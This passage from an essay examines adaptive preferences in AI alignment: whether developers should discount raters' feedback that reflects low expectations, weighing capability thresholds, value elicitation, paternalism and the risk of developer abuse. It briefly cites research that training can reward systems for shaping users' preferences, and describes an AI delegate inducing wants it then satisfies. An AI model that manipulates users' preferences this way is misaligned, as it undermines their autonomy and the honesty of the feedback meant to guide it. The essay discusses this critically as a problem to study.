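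Stanford's slides contain a formal version of such a threshold, though not for this purpose. The developer makes a system as useful as possible overall while keeping its quality for every group above a minimum. An average of 95% may hide 98% for one group and 87% for another, so the slides recommend a rule such as "no group below 90%". When preferences are adaptive, the measure of quality is crucial. If the developer uses satisfaction ratings, the system may easily meet the minimum for a badly served group with low expectations. Low expectations matter much less if the developer counts completed forms, although people who expect to fail may give up sooner.

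The developer needs a list of things people should be able to do, a test for each, and a level that counts as enough. Edelman and colleagues mention a formal account by London and Heidari that defines the benefit of AI assistance in terms of capabilities instead of preferences. This definition would distinguish trivial help from help with a person's plans for her life. The account is theoretical, but testing whether people can complete a form after reading an answer is an ordinary kind of experiment. Developers could begin with a few tasks where success is easy to check.

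This approach still relies partly on preferences. Nussbaum supports her list partly by observing that people who have had these opportunities want to keep them, and whoever sets the threshold may think 80% is plenty because nobody has ever achieved more. Thresholds also can't settle which of two poems is better. That limitation is fairly harmless, because adaptation matters most when people have come to accept lacking something important, and a capability test is easiest to justify in those cases.

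### Standards for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet the norms appropriate to its role, a standard that covers more of what a chatbot does. A translation system should meet the norms of good translation, and a general assistant should meet those of a good assistant. They think RLHF already works somewhat like this, since raters often apply a norm instead of reporting what they want.

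Asking raters a different question may therefore be enough in some cases. A rater who has adapted to stilted answers, and likes them because they are short, could still recognise that the natural answer is what a competent writer of her language would produce. If she has never read competent technical prose in her language, the developer needs a rater who has.

The ideal of a good assistant also affects how a system should treat a user's low expectations. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant is uncertain about what a user wants and doesn't assume that her preferences in one setting hold in another. It puts her values ahead of her immediate requests when the two differ, and lets those values change without manipulating her. If she asks for help making the best of her job, such an assistant would help, and might also mention that it could draft a request for promotion. It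 wouldn't infer that she never wants to hear about promotion, or lecture her about ambition.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected by a system to negotiate and agree on its standards. Adaptation can affect this negotiation too, because people who undervalue their own interests may settle for less, like the wife in the household bargaining example. Speakers of a poorly served language might readily agree to a standard that requires only intelligible answers. Some of the approaches Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour involve finding principles that nobody could reasonably reject. That helps if one asks what people would have good reason to reject, but not if one counts only the objections they actually make.

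### Asking about values

Edelman and colleagues would change what developers ask people. They object that a preference records which option someone ranks higher but not why, so it looks the same whether it came from a lasting commitment, social pressure or addiction. They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what counts as a value somewhat as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence. For example, a model might admit only things that people consider part of living well and exclude those they want merely as a means, such as money.

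Their main worked example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method developed by Klingefjord and others. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, rather than asking for a verdict. Someone who begins by citing the Bible against abortion may end up saying the girl should have a chance to consult mentors she trusts. People then judge whether a person who moved from one such value to another would have become wiser in that situation, and an algorithm combines these judgments to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans who tried the method, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

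Interviews like these could reveal some adaptation that isn't visible in a rater's choice alone. A rater who is asked why she chose the stilted answer might explain that long answers in her language are always badly translated. Her reason would not hold for a better system without this problem, so the developer would know not to apply her preference to it.

But people can also adapt their values. A woman may say that a sensible person doesn't ask for much, and mean it as a view about how to live. If most participants grew up under the same limits, they may judge that someone who moves from ambition to contentment has become wiser. Sometimes they will be right, as a Stoic would insist. The 89% figure shows that people accepted the procedure, but it isn't evidence that the winning values formed under good conditions. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical,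 with few implementations.

### Rules for acceptable preference change

A developer could also set conditions on how an AI system may change what people want, without deciding what they ought to want. Kanwal and Tran propose five such conditions in an untested mathematical sketch. A system should avoid setting a person's passing urges against her lasting values, and she should endorse the outcome when she looks back on it. Its influence on her preferences should stay within limits, and it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should protect her ability to shape her own future.

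Looking back is an unreliable check on adaptation, because Kanwal and Tran judge the outcome by a person's final preferences. The users in the feedback loop, whose wants moved from 0 to 0.3, would endorse a model at 0.3 whether they had adapted to it or learned something that made it the better choice.

Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence has a different weakness. It compares a person's preferences at each step with what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention by the system. The differences must not add up to more than a fixed budget, and no single difference may be too large. Suppose a woman picks natural answers with probability 0.2 and would continue to do so under the baseline, but a better chatbot raises the probability to 0.9. The difference is 0.7 every month, or 7 over ten months, while a chatbot that leaves her as she is scores zero. The rule would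 therefore treat the end of her adaptation as a large influence to be limited, and its continuation as no influence.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention helps to prevent manipulation but is inadequate where existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination. They also allow other baselines, such as what a human tutor would have done for a student. But choosing a baseline for someone who has adapted means deciding how her wants would have developed in better circumstances, and statistical correction depended on the same unknown.

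The condition about beliefs requires no such estimate. If a rater wrongly thinks that no AI system can write well in her language, a system may correct her and leave her to decide what she wants. A developer can also protect people's options without knowing what they want. Instead of training a chatbot to give everyone either the stilted answer or the natural one, the developer could offer both and let each user switch at any time. Users who like short answers would lose nothing, and those who had given up on good writing would see that they could now have it. The developer would still have to choose which answer appears first, and people who have stopped expecting anything better may never switch.

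## The charge of paternalism

A rater who prefers the stilted answer could object to any remedy that gives her preference less than full weight. She is an adult, she read both answers, and she said which one she liked better. If a developer halves the weight of her choice because it suspects she has settled for too little, it seems to claim to know better than she does what is good for her.

1. Each adult is the best judge of her own good, or at least the rightful one.
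2. A developer that discounts her rating as adaptive sets aside her judgment of her own good.
3. Setting aside a person's judgment in a matter that is hers to judge wrongs her.
4. Discounting her rating therefore wrongs her.

### The best judge and the rightful judge

A rater usually knows far more about her own life than a developer. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), London and Heidari's capability-based account of AI assistance, counts misjudging a person's goals as a form of unjustified paternalism. This can happen when someone designs a product to help people without understanding what they want from life. Still, people aren't always the best judges of their own interests. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred flattering answers that left them less willing to mend a quarrel. And a woman who has never read good technical prose in her language can't know what she would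 gain from it.

A person can have the right to make a decision without being the best judge of it. If a man spends his savings on a boat that his friends know he will hate, the decision is still his. So even if a preference is adaptive or mistaken, it doesn't follow that anyone else may overrule it.

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word on a matter, and nonalienation is living by one's own deep commitments. A woman with adaptive preferences keeps her sovereignty, but Enoch argues that her choices don't express nonalienation if injustice towards her shaped those preferences. His main example is a woman in a patriarchal community who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She may endorse this wholeheartedly, but Enoch takes her lack of inner protest as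 a sign of how deep the oppression goes. Aesop's fox is different because nobody wronged him. If the grapes had been his and someone had taken them from him, his preference would have had the same fault.

An injustice makes a preference less autonomous only if it shapes the preference in a certain way. Someone whose kidnapper locked him in a room with a piano may come to love playing, and that love can be fully his own. Enoch also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and thinks a person can make a preference her own by knowingly endorsing it later.

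He concludes that choices based on such preferences lack the protection against interference that autonomy usually provides, and he calls this conclusion dangerous. But the lack of protection is no reason to interfere, and there may be strong reasons not to. Interventions often fail, outsiders can rarely be sure what shaped a preference, and the woman's sovereignty is still at stake.

Enoch's criterion is awkward to apply to ratings. Suppose one rater has read only bad prose because her government banned schooling in her language, and another because her language has too few readers to support a publisher. Only the first has suffered a clear injustice, yet they are equally poor guides to what people with better books would want. The criterion concerns whether others may overrule a rater in her own life, not how much a developer can learn about other users from her rating. Pettigrew (2024)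 also separates these questions in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* and takes no position on whether a group should leave such preferences out when it combines its members' rankings.

Pettigrew doubts the criterion even for a person's own choices. He imagines a gay man who prizes self-sufficiency and lives in a violently homophobic society. The man joins an activist group only because he can't overcome the oppression alone, but over the years he comes to value acting with others for its own sake. This preference is a product of oppression, but it seems to be fully his.

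Pettigrew's other objection is that the criterion may be circular. Enoch judges whether preferences are sound partly by whether the society is oppressive, but whether it is oppressive depends partly on whether it satisfies people's sound preferences. If a society produces the same preferences it then satisfies, there may be no fact about whether it oppresses anyone. Enoch can reply that we often recognise a violation of rights without asking who is satisfied, as when a community expects only its women to go hungry. This reply helps less with an AI system that shapes its users' wants and then satisfies them, because it may have violated nobody's rights.

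In a later essay, *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew looks instead at how injustice produces a preference. Holt never wanted children but has one under unjust pressure from a partner and society. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenthood, and Holt comes to see dull, repetitive games as a way to bond. Pettigrew thinks Holt could give fully effective consent to a second child. He gives less weight to the consent of a woman who became self-denying because her community punished anything else, since the threat left her little room to make up her own mind.

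This suggests a practical standard for developers. A rater who has used both kinds of answer for some months, under no pressure to like either, has had the kind of contact Holt had. If she still prefers the stilted answers, the developer has little reason to think she has merely settled for them.

### An assistant for one user and a default for all

Another problem with the complaint is its assumption that a rating is a judgment of the rater's own good, when a pooled rating also helps decide what other people get. A pooled rating therefore belongs in Elster's forum, where people decide together, not in his market. Breakey makes much the same distinction, although he defends adaptive preferences.

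A developer that declines to treat a rating as decisive for everyone has therefore not interfered with the rater, provided she can still easily get what she prefers. A restaurant that ignores a customer's advice about its menu hasn't told him what to eat, but if it is the only restaurant in town, its menu largely determines what he eats. In the earlier example, ignoring the adapted raters cut the stilted answer from 50% of the system's output to 16%. Those raters would usually have picked that answer, and if no other system writes their language, they can't go elsewhere for it.

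An assistant tuned to one user is closer to Elster's market. If it learned from her ratings alone, discounting some of them on suspicion of adaptation would mean overruling her about her own affairs. A default that a company sets for millions of users belongs in the forum, where nobody's preference is decisive merely because she holds it. Many products combine the two by letting each user adjust a shared model. In these products, the objection to discounting is stronger for the adjustments than for the shared model.

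Even a personal assistant doesn't fit the market perfectly. Some of what it writes, such as the tenant's letter to her landlord, affects other people. It may also help create the wants it serves. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an AI delegate that acts on a person's stated goal while gradually making her less able to revise it. On this view, satisfying a want that the system induced is not the same as helping her flourish.

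Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, asks which of a user's values a personal advisor should follow as they change. An advisor that follows her current values will follow her lapses as well as her growth, while one that keeps to her original values will resist changes she has good reason to make. Lang proposes that the advisor reason with her by pointing out where her stated values, the values she hopes to have and her conduct conflict, and then leave the decision to her. An assistant could remind the worker who stopped wanting a promotion that she asked for help with an application last year, and ask whether she has changed her mind. If she says yes, it should believe her. Lang argues for this design on philosophical grounds and doesn't report a test of it.

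Kanwal and Tran would limit an assistant's influence according to a person's meta-preferences, which include her wishes about how far a system may shift what she wants. This partly answers the charge of paternalism because the limits come from her, but adaptation can affect those wishes too.

### Bargaining within constraints

A developer may also see adaptation where there is none. Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, criticises two pictures Western feminists have had of women in other cultures: the prisoner of patriarchy, who obeys only because others force her, and the dupe of patriarchy, who endorses everything it requires of her. Narayan thinks neither picture fits most women, and illustrates this with what veiled women of the Pirzada community said about the burqa.

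Many of the women Narayan discusses complained that the burqa made them faint in the heat and trip into drains, and that seclusion had deprived them of an education. But they also valued their standing in the community, and many saw the burqa as part of who they were. Some used it to slip off to the cinema after telling their husbands they were going to the bazaar. Narayan describes such choices as choices of a bundle, where a woman wants some parts but not others and lacks the power to separate them.

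Raters who compare two answers also choose between bundles of traits. The stilted answer in our example is the shorter one, so a rater may dislike its style and still pick it to save time. A developer that discounts her pick as adaptive treats her as a dupe when she has knowingly made a trade. The developer could check by offering a third answer that is both short and natural. If she prefers it to both of the others, her first pick was evidence that she wants brevity, not that she has settled for stilted prose. This test takes an afternoon rather than the nine months of the rating study, but it won't detect a rater who really has come to like stilted prose.

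Enoch agrees with Narayan that a woman's choice of the best among bad options still deserves full protection, and that removing that option without improving the others wrongs her further. He also argues that consenting to one option over others does not mean consenting to having only those options. A woman who becomes a man's third wife because her community offers nothing better has agreed to the marriage, but not to the community's rules. Similarly, a rater who picks B over A has not agreed that users should have to choose between them.

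Narayan proposes a thin standard of autonomy for deciding whether the state may use force. A choice meets it if a normal adult made it without literal coercion, even under heavy social pressure. She fears that more demanding standards would make it easy to dismiss other women's choices and then override them. She opposes laws that compel women to unveil, partly because, like laws that compel veiling, they expose women to the police. She favours giving women more education and employment instead, because these widen their choices.

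Halving a rating is far milder than sending the police, so Narayan's argument against coercion doesn't rule it out. Her suspicion of demanding standards is still relevant. A developer is most likely to question the autonomy of raters who live in poor or unfamiliar communities or, as Barnes would add, have disabilities, and less likely to ask whether its own engineers' preferences are adaptive.

### Changing minds without overruling anyone

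Elster anticipates that a social choice theorist might agree that adaptive preferences are undesirable but still argue that the only alternative to counting them is censorship or paternalism. On this view, any institution that tried to remove them would end up serving people who want power, and would do more harm than the preferences themselves. Elster replies that this overlooks Goodin's idea of self-censorship and Habermas's idea of public discussion, both of which leave people to revise their own preferences.

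This shows that there are alternatives, but Elster doesn't claim that they are safe from misuse. He asks whether requiring citizens to take part in discussion would itself be unwarranted interference. He also warns that if only the keenest take part, they may form a "self-elected elite" who care more about power than about the issues. A developer that asks raters to discuss their choices should therefore let them decline, and still count their ratings if they do.

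Sen leaves it to public reasoning to decide which capabilities matter and how much, instead of setting one list for everyone. A woman who regards an illness as a normal part of life can learn from others that it is preventable, and then argue with them about what the village should do, so she remains one of the people who decide. An AI developer who followed this approach would have to publish what it counts as a good answer and why, and change the standard if users gave good reasons against it. As with Elster's public discussion, the people with the fewest options may be the least able to take part.

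Nussbaum defends a list of opportunities that nobody has to use. Building a clinic is therefore not paternalistic towards a woman who would rather not see a doctor, but forcing her to attend would be. For a chatbot, this argument supports offering both natural and stilted answers, but it doesn't settle which should be the default.

The philosopher Serene Khader, who writes about adaptive preferences in development work, argues that outsiders should reach a judgment together with the people concerned. Khader treats a preference as suspect if it seems incompatible with a person's basic well-being and seems to have formed in bad conditions, but she doesn't think this is enough to judge it. A development worker should then talk with the people who hold the preference about what they value and what would improve their lives. The worker may find that the woman who eats last is making a sensible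 trade to keep her family's support, and should then help improve the terms of that trade.

Khader's approach allows for both Narayan's bargainers and the women in Andhra Pradesh who didn't know they were malnourished. It is too slow to apply to every comparison in a dataset of hundreds of thousands, but a developer could look for the few groups whose choices differ sharply from everyone else's, and ask some of their members to explain those choices and help decide what to do. This is worth doing only if the developer is prepared to find out that it was wrong about those groups.

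### The cost of a lost half-vote

Suppose the developer skips the conversation and gives half weight to every rater it believes has adapted to bad writing. As before, these are 40% of the raters. The same people also compare two ways for a chatbot to address elderly users, by title and surname (C) or by first name (D). Nobody has any reason to think that adaptation affects this choice. The majority group, the other 60%, picks C with probability 0.3, and the minority picks it with probability 0.9. With equal weights, the share for C is

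0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.54

and C wins. With half weight for the minority, it is

(0.18 + 0.5 × 0.36) / (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.36 / 0.80 = 0.45

and C loses, although no rater has changed her mind. The minority's share of the total weight has fallen from 40% to 25%. Any weight below 0.75 would have been enough to reverse the result.

If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty strength λ is 0.5, the trained system's use of C falls from 58% to 40%. At λ = 0.1, it falls from 83% to 12%. On the question about writing, the same half weight raised the share for the natural answer only from 50% to 57.5%. The half weight therefore takes away the minority's say about manners while correcting the prose only slightly.

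How serious this is depends on why the developer collects ratings. If it uses them as evidence, it has discarded good evidence about how to address elderly people. If it means to give raters a say, it has taken some of that say away on a matter where nobody had questioned their judgment. That wrong isn't paternalism, because the developer overruled the raters by accident rather than for their own sake.

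The obvious fix is to apply the lower weight only to comparisons about writing, which restores C's 0.54. But the developer then has to decide which comparisons adaptation has affected, as well as which people. A long answer that addresses the user formally may differ from the alternative in both style and manners, and a lower weight on that comparison will apply to both.

### Developers as judges of preferences

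At present, the company that sells the system would usually make these decisions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes a related worry about correcting ratings for psychological effects in general. Such a correction assumes that people have "true" values which the effect obscures. The paper raises the questions of whether these values exist, and whether correction could remove valuable information or give someone a way to get rid of inconvenient feedback.

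The theory of adaptive preferences is unusually easy to abuse, because a company can classify people's contentment as adaptive or genuine according to what makes or saves it money. A company that sells AI companions could claim that people who don't want one have merely adapted to loneliness, and present any desire created by a month's trial as their real preference. The same company could avoid the expense of improving its model's writing in a minor language by treating the low expectations of the language's speakers as an authentic taste for brevity.

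Raters would find it hard to disprove a company's claim that their preferences are adaptive. If a woman insists that she doesn't want a companion, the company can answer that people who have adapted usually say the same. Elster, Sen and Nussbaum all have reasons for looking past what people say, but a developer can use those reasons to sell a product without sharing their concerns.

A developer could publish its criterion for adaptation before seeing how the criterion changes the results, and report the winning answers with and without the discount. It could also let outsiders, including the raters, challenge its decision. Outsiders should be most suspicious when a discount favours the more profitable answer. These steps would not make the developer impartial, but they would make selective use of the theory easier to detect.

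*Beneficent Intelligence* adds that paternalism is unjustified if one could have given the person the relevant information and let her choose. By this standard, a developer that can show raters better answers is not justified in guessing what the raters would say about those answers.

### Whether accepting a rating is neutral

A developer that counts every rating equally to avoid judging anyone still takes a side, because it has chosen that method over others. Rawat lists several alternatives, including personalised models and voting rules that make the method of aggregation explicit.

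Taking ratings at face value also gives influence to whoever limited the raters' options. In the earlier example of the eighty workers, the employers who froze promotions gave no ratings, but their decision shaped the advice the system gave workers at other firms. Nussbaum makes a similar point about culture. People accuse her of paternalism for questioning traditions that themselves tell women how to live.

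The developer may itself help shape what raters want, since Carroll and colleagues showed that training can reward a system for shaping preferences. A developer that refuses on principle to ask where a preference came from can't object when its own product is the source.

Discounting a rater's feedback is more open to the charge of paternalism than accepting it. Equal weight can produce a bad result, but only discounting requires the developer to judge that one rater's opinion is worth less than her neighbour's. A developer that makes this judgment owes her a reason it would be willing to tell her. It could say that she had never been able to read anything better, and that it was choosing answers for people who could. She might disagree, but she could argue with that or ask to see the better answers. If the only reason was that people from her region tend to settle for less, she would be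 right to feel insulted.
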